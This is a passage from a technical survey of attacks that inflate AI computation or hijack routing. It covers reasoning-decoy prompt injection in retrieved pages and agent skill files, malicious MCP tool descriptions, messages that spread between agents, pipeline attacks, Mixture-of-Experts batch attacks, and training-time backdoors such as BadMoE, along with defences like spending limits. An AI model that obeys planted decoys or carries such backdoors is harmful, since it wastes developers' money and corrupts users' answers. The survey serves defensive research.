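The attack replaces each part of E with the nearest real token from an open model's vocabulary and sends the resulting prompt to the service. CMA-ES, a standard search method, draws several candidates for z from a normal distribution, keeps those whose prompts produce the longest outputs, and shifts the distribution towards them. Li and colleagues used 20-token prompts and a latent dimension of 20.

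The attack was tested on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and counted as successful if the output reached 4,096 tokens. Finding a successful prompt took about 10,000 tokens on four of the models and up to 100,000 on the others. At the time, this cost $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1, $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for one of OpenAI's models.

A search budget of 10,000 tokens allows only two outputs of 4,096 tokens, plus some shorter ones, so prompts that cause long output may be common on these models. The 4,096-token threshold is low for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 would pass it on a typical AIME problem, so reaching it doesn't show that a prompt causes the "infinite thinking" in the paper's title.

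ThinkTrap also worked on Llama 3.2, which has no reasoning stage, so the attack isn't specific to reasoning. Higher temperatures lengthened the outputs ThinkTrap induced, whereas they weakened Engorgio on some models. Li and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the end-of-sequence token less dominant where a sentence would normally finish.

### Making the question itself hard to read

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a share of the characters in a user's question with numeric codes in varying number bases, and adds a note explaining how to decode them. The model has to convert each code before it can answer, but it can still answer correctly because the question hasn't changed.

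| Test | o3, ordinary tokens | o3, attacked tokens | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 769 | 2,153 | 2.8 | 97.6% → 97.6% |
| Longer programming tasks (BigCodeBench) | 1,590 | 3,355 | 2.1 | 62.7% → 66.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,571 | 11,798 | 1.4 | 90.8% → 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,992 | 13,630 | 1.4 | 83.3% → 87.5% |

The attack added more tokens on the AIME problems than on the programming tasks, although it increased the token counts for AIME by smaller factors. On HumanEval, the average response time rose from 17 to 36 seconds.

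The attack needs the explanatory note. Without it, two open models tended to write shorter responses, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the models guessing the altered words from the surrounding text. Altering more than half of the characters didn't lengthen the output much further and made wrong answers more likely.

This attack takes almost no effort to prepare, because a simple program can rewrite the question without querying the target model. But the rewritten question is longer, and it looks strange enough that an operator who knows the format can easily recognise it. Zhu and colleagues also propose encoding parts of a web page that an application might retrieve, so that another user's request triggers the extra computation.

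### Decoy problems in content the model reads

OverThink, an attack by Kumar and colleagues, uses this second delivery channel. The attacker hides an unrelated problem in a web page or document that an application retrieves to answer a user's ordinary question. The model solves the problem in its reasoning, then answers the question.

The decoy is usually a Markov decision process, a standard exercise that takes many small, checkable calculations to find the long-run reward of moving between several states. Kumar and colleagues strengthen the decoy by measuring how much reasoning several decoys cause, showing the best ones to a language model, asking it for new variants, and repeating the process.

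The attacker's instructions must also give a plausible reason to solve the decoy problem without mentioning it in the answer. When Kumar and colleagues' instructions were unconvincing, the model sometimes wrote that the request looked suspicious and did not solve the decoy. When the decoy was too complicated, the model sometimes skipped the calculation and assumed a result. The instructions that worked made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's result.

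The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with a general-purpose decoy, one that the attacker can insert into any text.

| Model | Questions about web pages (FreshQA) | Questions about short passages (SQuAD) | Murder mysteries (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 160 → 7,440 | 1,300 → 7,710 |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 | 140 → 4,900 | 650 → 4,920 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 150 → 2,940 | 1,030 → 5,770 |
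| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 160 → 6,120 | 1,180 → 5,680 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 140 → 2,870 | 670 → 1,810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 220 → 4,450 | 380 → 710 |

The well-known 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens is for o1 on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, o1's increase was only 6-fold, although the decoy added roughly the same number of tokens in each test, between 6,400 and 7,300. The factor varies mainly because SQuAD's passages are short and its questions easy, so o1 normally needs only 160 reasoning tokens.

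Accuracy on the web-page questions changed by at most five percentage points across nine models. The largest losses were on other tasks, where Grok fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD and Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

An attacker who targets one particular page can instead weave the decoy into the page's subject, so that the calculation seems necessary for understanding the text. Gu and colleagues report that this context-aware version lengthens reasoning by a factor of at most 7.8. Kumar and colleagues' updated paper reports much larger increases for GPT-5 on the web-page questions, 24-fold without optimisation and 28-fold with it. The general version produced increases of 6-fold and 21-fold. The paper describes the general version as stronger, but its results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 contradict this.

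For most of the models, Kumar and colleagues' decoys add only about 330 tokens to the input. An attacker can optimise the decoys on one model and use them on another, but the effect varies. Decoys optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself, but decoys optimised on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold. Once a decoy is in place, other people's questions trigger the attack at no further cost to the attacker.

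OverThink can also attack coding agents through the files they read. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, decoys in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task, multiplied reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode, 4.3 in Codex and 2.8 in Claude Code. They describe Claude Code as more robust, partly because decoys in program code or README files multiplied its reasoning tokens by only 1.1 and 1.4. But its output tokens rose by factors of 2.1 and 2.6 in those cases, and by 4.2 with skill files. The agents were writing extra programs to solve the decoys, so counting only reasoning tokens understates the damage.

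Images with distracting details had a smaller effect, multiplying reasoning tokens by 1.5 to 2.7. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to robots by placing text in the camera's view.

### Attacks through weights and training

An attacker with full access to a model can optimise a suffix directly. Kumar and colleagues cite one such attack that made a model take up to nine times as many reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues describe another, Deadlock, which repeatedly triggers words such as "Wait" or "But" at the end of a reasoning step so that the model keeps starting new ones.

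Reasoning backdoors instead plant overthinking during training. BadThink makes a model overthink when its input contains a secret trigger. BadReasoner, an attack cited in *FragToken* (2026), lets the attacker tune how much the model overthinks. The attacker must control the training or its data, but after that only has to get the trigger into a request.

A backdoor that lengthens a model's reasoning may need little tampering, judging by denial-of-service poisoning, a related attack on output length. Gu and colleagues report that poisoning less than 1% of the training data made models generate endlessly on every triggered request. The backdoor also survived later safety training.

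### What still works on newer models

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable to OverThink. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 generated 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini.

The evidence for OpenAI's models depends on which models and tests are compared. The older o1 generated 7,150 tokens on the same questions, about twice as many as GPT-5, and GPT-5 generated fewer tokens than o3-mini on SQuAD. Generating more tokens under attack also doesn't imply a higher amplification factor, since a newer model may reason for longer on ordinary questions too.

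Some models ignore the decoy. When Zhu and colleagues inserted OverThink's general template into HumanEval tasks, o3-mini's output rose from 839 to 9,200 tokens, but o3's rose only from 769 to 951. On BigCodeBench, the open model QwQ-32B followed the decoy so far that its accuracy fell from 63% to 15%, which a user would notice.

In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (July 2026), Mou, Ni and colleagues reran three of these attacks on newer models. The table gives the ordinary number of generated tokens, including reasoning, and the factor by which each attack raised it. RolePlay is their own attack.

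| Model | Ordinary tokens | OverThink | ExtendAttack | Genetic algorithm | RolePlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,445 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,936 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4,017 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,340 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

OverThink's factors are far below 46, but these tasks already required thousands of tokens before the attack. The attack added about 9,900 tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than it had added on o1. Qwen 3.5 Plus was largely resistant, with only about 200 tokens added.

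ExtendAttack at least doubled the output of all four models. The genetic attack did so on three, but often by lengthening the visible answer. On Qwen 3.5 Plus, the reasoning grew by only 3%, while the answer grew from 374 to 5,032 tokens. Mou and colleagues' version of the genetic attack used prompts of 1,000 to 2,800 tokens, compared with 90 to 165 in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, so it may not be a faithful replication.

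RolePlay uses a language model to analyse a question and invent a character who would answer it inefficiently, for example by checking everything repeatedly. It then places the character's description before the question. The attack needs no optimisation, but much of the added length is in the visible answer. Even a plain request for step-by-step instructions doubled GPT-5 nano's output, a slightly larger increase than OverThink caused.

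Each group ranks its own attack higher, partly because the two groups tested under different conditions. Liu and colleagues sent prompts directly to the models and found ReasoningBomb more than twice as effective as OverThink's decoy. Kumar and colleagues tested o1 on questions with retrieved web pages, where ReasoningBomb raised reasoning from 920 tokens to only 1,100, while OverThink raised it to 13,500. These results don't show how models released since July 2026 respond.

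### When the attacker doesn't pay

When customers pay for every token, a direct attack harms only the attacker, apart from any delay it causes for other users. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, a thousand SimpleQA questions cost about $12 and a thousand ReasoningBomb puzzles about $68. The attacker pays the $68, and the provider may even make a profit.

Under a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who sends a thousand puzzles that trigger long reasoning pays the same as one who sends a thousand ordinary questions, and the provider pays for the extra computation. Limiting the number of messages doesn't solve this, because the attacker makes each message use more computation. The provider can still calculate its maximum loss per account from the message limit and the token limit per message.

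Attackers pay nothing on free tiers. Zhu and colleagues name Google AI Studio and Zhipu AI as services with free access, and Li and colleagues note that some companies offer open models free to promote their platforms. If no daily quota applies, an account that sends ten requests a minute, each producing 4,096 tokens, can generate about 59 million tokens a day. Those tokens would be worth about $590 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's mid-2025 price of $10 per million. An attacker can also open several accounts.

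Per-token billing does not protect against planted content, because the application's developer pays for the extra tokens and the attacker does not. OverThink's general decoy adds about 3,050 reasoning tokens to each GPT-5 answer about a web page, which costs roughly three cents. If an application retrieves the page for 100,000 questions, its developer pays an extra $3,050. Kumar and colleagues point out that the user may suffer too, because a model that reaches its token limit while reasoning can return an incomplete or empty answer, which the developer still pays for.

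## Exhausting agents, tool chains and multi-model pipelines

Attacks on reasoning lengthen a single response, up to its token limit. An agent calls a model many times for one task, with a new limit each time, and it usually decides for itself when the task is finished. It also reads outside content at almost every step, including web pages, files and error messages. An attacker can plant decoys like OverThink's in that content, or use it to make the agent take more steps.

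### Why each step costs more than the last

A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls. At each step it therefore has to read the history of the task again, including everything that earlier tool calls returned. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each step adds T tokens. Over N steps, the model reads

N P + T N (N − 1) / 2

input tokens, according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*. If P and T are both 2,000, a run of 10 steps reads 110,000 tokens and a run of 20 steps reads 420,000. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the reading.

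Many services cache context they have already processed and charge less to reread it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20-step run costs as much as 78,000 ordinary input tokens and the 10-step run as much as 29,000. Doubling the steps then multiplies the input cost by 2.7, compared with 3.8 without caching.

By the same formula, a long tool result adds the most input tokens when it comes early in a task. If a tool returns 10,000 unnecessary tokens after the first of 20 steps, the model processes them in each of the 19 remaining steps, which adds 190,000 input tokens.

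### Tools that demand many calls

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The server that provides a tool also supplies a text description of the tool and its arguments. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious servers that differ from legitimate ones only in these descriptions and in the messages they return before the final result. The server makes the agent send a series of calls, each containing a long, useless list, before it returns the correct result and the agent can finish its task.

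They used Monte Carlo tree search to find effective wording. This method makes small edits, tests them on a few tasks, and explores further from the versions that work best. The table shows some results on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. The last column counts only tasks in which the agent both made the long series of calls and gave a correct answer.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary output tokens | Under attack | Factor | Tasks solved without attack | Attacked and solved |
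|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Large, ToolBench | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The "658×" cost in the paper's abstract is a ratio of output tokens, not of prices. It comes from one of the 12 combinations of model and task collection, and is so high because the model, Mistral Large, normally needed only 87 tokens. This was the only combination whose output under attack averaged fewer than 60,000 tokens.

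As with single long outputs, the token totals depend on the experiment's limits. The attack used about six tool calls of at most 16,384 tokens each, so the maximum was roughly 98,000 tokens. The attacked outputs reached 58% to 92% of that maximum.

Malicious wording that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand, without the search, led agents to produce between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens. The search often lengthened the output further and made the attack more reliable. With Qwen3-32B on ToolBench, for example, the share of tasks that the agent both prolonged and solved rose from 51.3% to 80.5%.

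The tests used real models but ran them in a simulated agent with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. The attack raised energy use by a factor of about 100 to 560 and slowed other work on the same machines.

An attack on a more realistic system increased token use by much less. *Clawdrain* (2026) used a malicious skill, a package of instructions for an agent, to exhaust tokens in OpenClaw, an agent product. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the attack multiplied token use by 6 to 7 in a production-like deployment with a real commercial model, and by about 9 when it failed in a way that used even more tokens. The attack differs from the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone.

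Weaknesses of this kind seem to be common in agent software. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also cite AgentDoS, an automated search for inputs that exhaust an agent's resources. It found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

Coding agents are also vulnerable because they normally retry after errors. In an attack from *CARI* (2026), a compromised backend responds to a failed test with false instructions to rebuild and test again. The attacker chooses how many attempts to ask for, so the amount of computation depends on when the agent stops trying.

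An attacker who controls a tool may also prefer to use the agent's computation rather than waste it. In LeechHijack, manipulated tool results give the agent extra tasks from an outsider. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the agent does these tasks while its output to the user looks normal. The attacker has a reason to keep each task small, since a sudden rise in the victim's bill could expose the attack, so a low amplification factor would not mean that the attack had failed.

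### Padded results on commercial services

Zhang, Xia and colleagues used their own malicious tool server to test the cost of rereading on commercial model services, with agents running models from six families. The server returned plausible results padded with unnecessary text, along with a reason to make another call. Some versions changed the format of the padding or began with small results and enlarged them later. Another asked for long written analyses, which raised output costs rather than input costs.

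The clearest evidence is that the attacks raised the average cost of a session about 60-fold, though the baseline is small, at nine ordinary sessions. The 69 attacked sessions for which list prices were available cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, compared with $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most for the ordinary sessions.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger number, 14,293, which is the ratio of all input tokens in a session to the input tokens in its first call. This is not an amplification factor in the usual sense, since the ordinary 20-step run above would score 420,000 / 2,000 = 210 without any attacker.

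Constant padding, the crudest attack, was not always the most effective. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions that used it ended within two turns, by which point the agent had read an average of 23 times the input of its first call. When the padding started small, the average was 386 times. An attacker therefore has to keep the agent working as well as fill its context.

### Messages that spread between agents

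Some systems divide a task among several agents that send each other messages. A malicious instruction can spread through these messages, even if the attacker can reach only one agent.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a blocked agent as one that keeps producing the same useless response from some point onward. The attack inserts a message that makes an agent repeat it and pass it to its neighbours, which then do the same. In principle, the message can reach every agent connected to the first one, directly or indirectly.

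The tests used groups of agents built with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and running on commercial models. The agents talked freely in an experimental setting, not in a deployed product. The table shows the average percentage of blocked agents in groups of ten. The comparison attack is simply an instruction to repeat the last action many times and tell the other agents to do the same.

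| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, comparison | Camel, CORBA | Camel, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 52 | 92 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 41 | 76 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 | 31 | 36 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56 | 44 | 54 | 53 |

CORBA blocked many more agents than the comparison attack did when the agents ran on the two GPT-4 models, but it had no advantage on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents could talk only to certain neighbours, in chains, rings, trees and other arrangements, CORBA did better than the comparison attack in every case, blocking between 57% and 98% of agents. Stars, in which one central agent connects to all the others, were especially vulnerable.

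These percentages measure how much of a group stops doing useful work, not how many tokens the group used or what they cost, so they can't be compared with the amplification factors of other attacks.

A language model that monitored the conversation intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. But it had been told to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, not repeated harmless messages. A simple check for agents that keep sending the same text might do better. Attackers can also exhaust safety filters that reason about each message.

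A message that changes as it spreads would be harder to recognise. *Mobius Injection*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, describes one that has no stopping condition and changes as it passes between agents, triggering further work at each one. Gu and colleagues report that a single injection increased the number of calls at one agent by a factor of up to 51, and the 95th-percentile delay in a network of several agents by a factor of up to 229.

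An attacker can also make agents hand a task back and forth. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tests this in CrewAI, another framework for groups of agents, with a task that involves reading customer reviews before buying a product. Text on a web page directs one agent to delegate its problem back to the agent that gave it the task. The resulting loop uses up the permitted steps and leaves tool calls unanswered, which breaks the run. The experiment assumes the attacker has already placed the text on the page. A step limit ends such a loop, but the user's task remains unfinished.

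### Steering a pipeline onto its most expensive path

Many systems that analyse images use several specialised models in a fixed arrangement instead of an agent. In a traffic camera system, for example, a detector may find objects in each frame, then send crops of people to a recognition model and crops of cars to a number-plate reader. The detector's output determines which models run next and how often.

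In the traffic pipeline in *AESOP*, false car detections add about 32 times as much computation as false person detections. Person recognition takes 10.4 billion operations for each detection, while the plate reader takes 332 billion. An altered frame that made the detector find 80 nonexistent objects would therefore add about 830 billion operations if they looked like people, or about 26,600 billion if they looked like cars.

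The attack therefore begins by profiling the pipeline. For each model, it estimates

attacked cost / ordinary cost − 1

and adds these scores along each possible path. It picks the path with the highest total, then searches for a small change to the image that sends as much work as possible along it. Models that contribute more to the path's score get more weight in the search. In the traffic pipeline, targeting cars increased the number of operations 1,254-fold, while targeting people increased it 41-fold.

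The largest increase across five pipelines was 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for the best attack on a single model, using the same images and the same limit on visible changes. In both cases, the attacker had full access to the models. An attacker who knew the pipeline's structure but not the models' weights increased operations by a factor of up to 58 and delay by a factor of up to 17.

These factors also depend heavily on the baseline. On a busy road where the detector normally finds ten cars, finding 80 would only increase the plate reader's work to eight times its usual level.

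The five pipelines also used models with untrained weights. Untrained models can show how work flows through a pipeline, but they may detect a different number of objects in an ordinary image than a working system would. For a wildlife camera, *AESOP* reports that the attack raised delay from 21 milliseconds to 8.8 seconds and energy per image from 0.04 to 1,720 joules. These figures imply that average power rose from about 2 watts to 195, which suggests that the measurement without the attack left out some of the energy used. In a pipeline for missing-child alerts, delay rose only from 5 to 25 seconds.

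A more realistic version of the traffic pipeline provides better evidence. It used trained models, processed detections in batches, stored them in buffers of limited size, and discarded those with low confidence. The confidence rule didn't stop the attack, because the false detections had high confidence. Throughput fell from 0.578 images per second to 0.006, or about one image every three minutes.

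Limited buffers could restore throughput, but only by discarding 96.7% of the detections. Many of these were presumably false, so discarding them did no harm. But a buffer that discards detections regardless of their content also loses almost all the real cars and people. This version was an experiment, not an operating traffic system, but buffers and batches of this kind are common in practice.

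### Agents that waste effort without an attacker

Agents can also use more computation than a task needs even without an attack. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues. They ran 19 models in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and analysed about 3,900 records of the agents' work.

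In this study, "overthinking" means relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be testing its ideas. Some agents kept making plans without carrying them out. Others issued several dependent commands at once without waiting for the results, or gave up because they predicted a solution would fail. A language model scored each record from 0 to 10 for such behaviour. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer issues.

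An agent that gives up early may use very little computation, so the score doesn't directly measure how much is wasted. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher at its low reasoning setting (2.8) than at its high one (2.4), although the low setting was much cheaper.

| How o1 ran | Issues solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, low reasoning effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Once, high reasoning effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
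| Twice, low effort, keeping the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three times, low effort, keeping the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |

Cuadron and colleagues conclude that reducing overthinking can cut costs by 43%, from $1,400 to $800. Most of that saving comes from the cheaper setting. Using the overthinking score to pick the better of two attempts raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%. The $800 excludes the cost of the model that reads and scores the attempts.

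Agents can keep using resources after their visible work has ended. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that agents with operating system access may start background processes without a clear condition for ending them.

### Step limits and spending limits

An operator can limit the damage without recognising an attack. If a run can have at most 15 steps, and the starting prompt and each step's additions are limited to 2,000 tokens each, the model can't read more than 240,000 input tokens in total, even if it rereads the whole history at every step. In a group of agents, the step limit has to cover the whole group. Otherwise ten agents with 15 steps each can take 150 steps, and more if they can start new agents.

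Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls against the *Beyond Max Tokens* attack. The limits capped resource use, but the attack adapted by using as much of the allowance as it could and still succeeded on most models. Two safety models and a prompt asking the agent to check its own behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. The extra calls looked like a required part of using the tool.

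Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a broader set of controls. Before each new model call, the program running the agent checks the size of the prompt, how fast it has grown, the number of tool calls and the money spent. They replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed limits on these quantities, and all three settings stopped every attack. At the moderate setting, the check on prompt growth raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

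At the moderate setting, the fixed step limit allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls and cut off all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule that considered context growth before limiting steps interrupted none of these workflows, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

An adaptive attacker would try to stay below the growth threshold. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the controls with seven sequences, most of them designed to do this, and none cost more than about $0.105 before a limit stopped it. But they ran these tests offline against the original rules, which included the fixed step limit. The revised rule would allow slow-growing attacks more steps, so stopping them would depend more on the limits on prompt size and spending.

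Looking for repeated text would be a less reliable defence against loops than limiting the total number of tool calls. One attack changes the format of its padding each time, and another spreads the loop across several tools so that no single tool receives a suspicious series of calls. The limit still applies to both.

Spending limits, like step limits, can stop legitimate tasks before they finish. In a live test with Mistral Small 4, an agent with a fixed limit of $0.10 completed 13 of 24 workflows. Zhang, Xia and colleagues then raised the limit to $0.13 and $0.16 when the program confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent completed 22 of the 24 workflows, and the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113.

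Part of this improvement must come from the larger budget. The test didn't include a fixed limit of $0.16, and that limit alone might have allowed just as many workflows to finish. Milestones should help mainly during an attack, since an agent that makes no progress stops at $0.10. The agent's own report of progress doesn't count, because a malicious tool could influence it. An operator therefore needs tasks with intermediate results that a program can check, and these are easier to define for collecting a list of records than for open-ended research.

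Another way to reduce the cost is to shorten old tool results before the model reads them again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared keeping the full results, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries that a program wrote using fixed rules. When the results contained unnecessary material, keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than either alternative. When later steps needed earlier results, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks with each of two providers if those results were deleted. With summaries, it completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

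They also searched 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and related software and found visible signs of any of these safeguards in only 71. This is weak evidence that agents lack protection, because the limits belong in the program that runs the agent. A malicious server would have no reason to enforce them.

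## How altered routing and reasoning length change a model's answers

If the input determines which parts of a network run, an attacker who changes which parts run may change the answer as well as the amount of computation. DeepSloth, for example, lowered accuracy while keeping networks from exiting early. Lower accuracy alone shows only that the attack made the answers worse. An attacker steers a model by choosing an outcome in advance, such as a particular label, and getting it far more often than the model would otherwise produce it.

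Rerouting tokens sometimes barely changes a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built a router backdoor to overload one processor by sending over 90% of a triggered request's assignments to a few experts. With the trigger present, Mixtral's accuracy on two standard tests stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the clean model's. Qwen1.5-MoE lost about 7.5 points on each test, but about half of that loss also occurred without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained the router to keep predicting text well, so rerouting without such training might do more harm.

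### When one request changes another user's answer

When an MoE system caps the number of tokens each expert can process, requests in the same batch compete for places. In a common scheme, the system fills these places in batch order, and a token whose expert is full either skips that expert or goes to another one. Suppose two requests have two tokens each, and the router's first choice for all four is an expert with room for two. The earlier request takes both places, so the system processes the later one differently than it would alone.

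*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack on Mixtral-8x7B that exploits the limit on how many tokens each expert can accept. The victim's request was 1 + 1, in a batch of eight requests totalling 96 tokens. Each expert could accept 38 tokens, about 1.6 times the 24 it would receive if the load were balanced. The attacker wrote the other seven requests, changed their tokens at random, and kept changes that made the correct answer less likely relative to its closest competitor. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and displaced the only victim token routed to it, and the model's most likely answer had changed from 2 to 1.

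The conditions were very favourable to the attacker, who controlled seven of the eight requests, put the victim's last, and could see the model's probabilities for the victim's next token. The model also originally favoured the correct answer only narrowly, giving it a probability of 26% against about 20% for the wrong one. The attack failed when the victim came first in the batch, or when each expert could accept at least twice its balanced share. When Hayes and colleagues reused the hostile requests against two other sums, only one answer changed.

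This experiment shows only a loss of quality, because the search accepted any wrong answer. In another test, an attacker with full access to the model chose an expert in advance and, within 28 rounds, displaced all six victim tokens that used it. This gave the attacker control over which expert the victim lost, but not over the model's answer.

Mixtral doesn't cap the number of tokens each expert processes by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add a cap. He and colleagues report that existing MoE models often process every token at inference, however unevenly the tokens are spread across experts. The attack can't work on such models because they have no limit to fill. Hayes and colleagues also found that shuffling the batch or choosing experts partly at random stopped their search, although neither guarantees protection against a better search.

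But the conditions could return as operators try to save computation. The speed-up proposed by He and colleagues restores a cap. Its best version rejects the tokens with the lowest router scores, so the order of requests no longer matters, but an attacker's high-scoring tokens could still displace another user's. Other methods have no cap, but redirect tokens to experts that the batch is already using, or limit how many different experts a batch can use. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeStart* that these methods also make a token's computation depend on the other requests in its batch.

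A model's output can vary with the batch even without an attacker. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated each test five times per model with different batch contexts. The MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave three or four distinct outputs per test, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. But Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, also gave two. The experiment didn't record which experts ran, so it can't show whether routing changes caused the variation.

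Dependence between requests can also threaten confidentiality. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) attacks expert-choice routing, in which experts choose which tokens they process. The attacker submits guesses at the victim's prompt in the same batch as the prompt itself. A correct guess triggers the rule that breaks ties between tokens, which detectably changes the model's output. The attacker can use these changes to recover the prompt.

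### A backdoor that activates in large batches

An attacker who publishes a model can use the cap on how many tokens each expert processes to get a chosen answer. In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this kind into image classifiers. They trained an early MoE layer to push any picture with a trigger towards a target label, and a deeper MoE layer, the neutraliser, to cancel that effect. The neutraliser works only if its experts process all the tokens sent to them.

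The published configuration gives the neutraliser ample capacity for small batches and little for large ones, and drops the most informative tokens first. When a busy server puts many images in one batch, the neutraliser stops working and the backdoor takes effect. The model gave triggered images the attacker's label 76% to 87% of the time in large batches and less than 9% of the time in small ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original.

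Four standard backdoor defences missed the attack because they examine single images or small batches. Testing at the batch size used in deployment would avoid this problem, although the tester would still have to find the trigger. The attack also relies on the operator adopting the publisher's settings, so giving the neutraliser enough capacity at every batch size should keep the backdoor inactive.

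### Tying a trigger to rarely used experts

*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor into the experts of a language model. The attacker finds two experts in one layer that the model rarely uses for a particular task, then searches for a short trigger that the router tends to send to them. Finally, the attacker leaves the router unchanged and fine-tunes those experts, along with small additions to the attention layers, on data in which 1% of the examples contain the trigger and the desired output.

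In one test of this attack, the trigger was meant to make the model begin its answer with an insult, and the average success rate was at least 97.8% on each of three models. The attack was less reliable at forcing a chosen label in emotion classification, with average success rates between 62% and 93%. Across 2,464 ordinary inputs, one model produced the insult once and the other two never did.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the chosen experts caused the behaviour. When they restored the original weights of those two experts, the attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to zero in 200 attempts on every model. Restoring two other experts made no difference. Forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the insult. The attack therefore depends on these experts, but sending tokens to them only works if the trigger also changes the model's internal state.

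Choosing rarely used experts matters less than the attack's design suggests. On OLMoE, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with randomly chosen experts and 99.5% of the time with the least used ones. On Mixtral, an ordinary fixed trigger worked about as well as the optimised one when there was no defence. ONION, a filter that removes improbable words, reduced the fixed trigger's success rate on Mixtral by about 60 percentage points and the optimised trigger's by at most 3. This was true whether the attacker had trained two experts or all of them, so the optimised trigger's wording provides most of the protection against this filter.

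The table shows how several defences affected the insult backdoor on Mixtral. A language model rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.89 |
| ONION | 96% | 5.08 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning weights | 85.5% | 5.50 |
| CROW, a method of repairing the model | 81.5% | 5.31 |
| Removing rarely used experts | 0% | 3.27 |
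| Redirecting tokens from the two least used experts in each layer | 18% | 5.30 |

Removing rarely used experts eliminates the backdoor but ruins the model, because experts rarely used in one task may be essential in another. Redirecting tokens preserves more of the model's ability, but accuracy on an unrelated product-classification task still fell from 75% to 56%. On OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer instead of eight, redirection cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.5%, and accuracy on the same task fell only from 52% to 47%.

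Monitoring how much the model uses each expert is a poor way to find the backdoor. Even when every input contained the trigger, the model used the altered experts less than the median expert. A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can do better by comparing the size of each expert's output between the two models. This check flagged 55% of test prompts on the backdoored model, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Comparing weights identified the two altered experts, but harmless fine-tuning can change weights by similar amounts.

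### Training refusals to survive a change in routing

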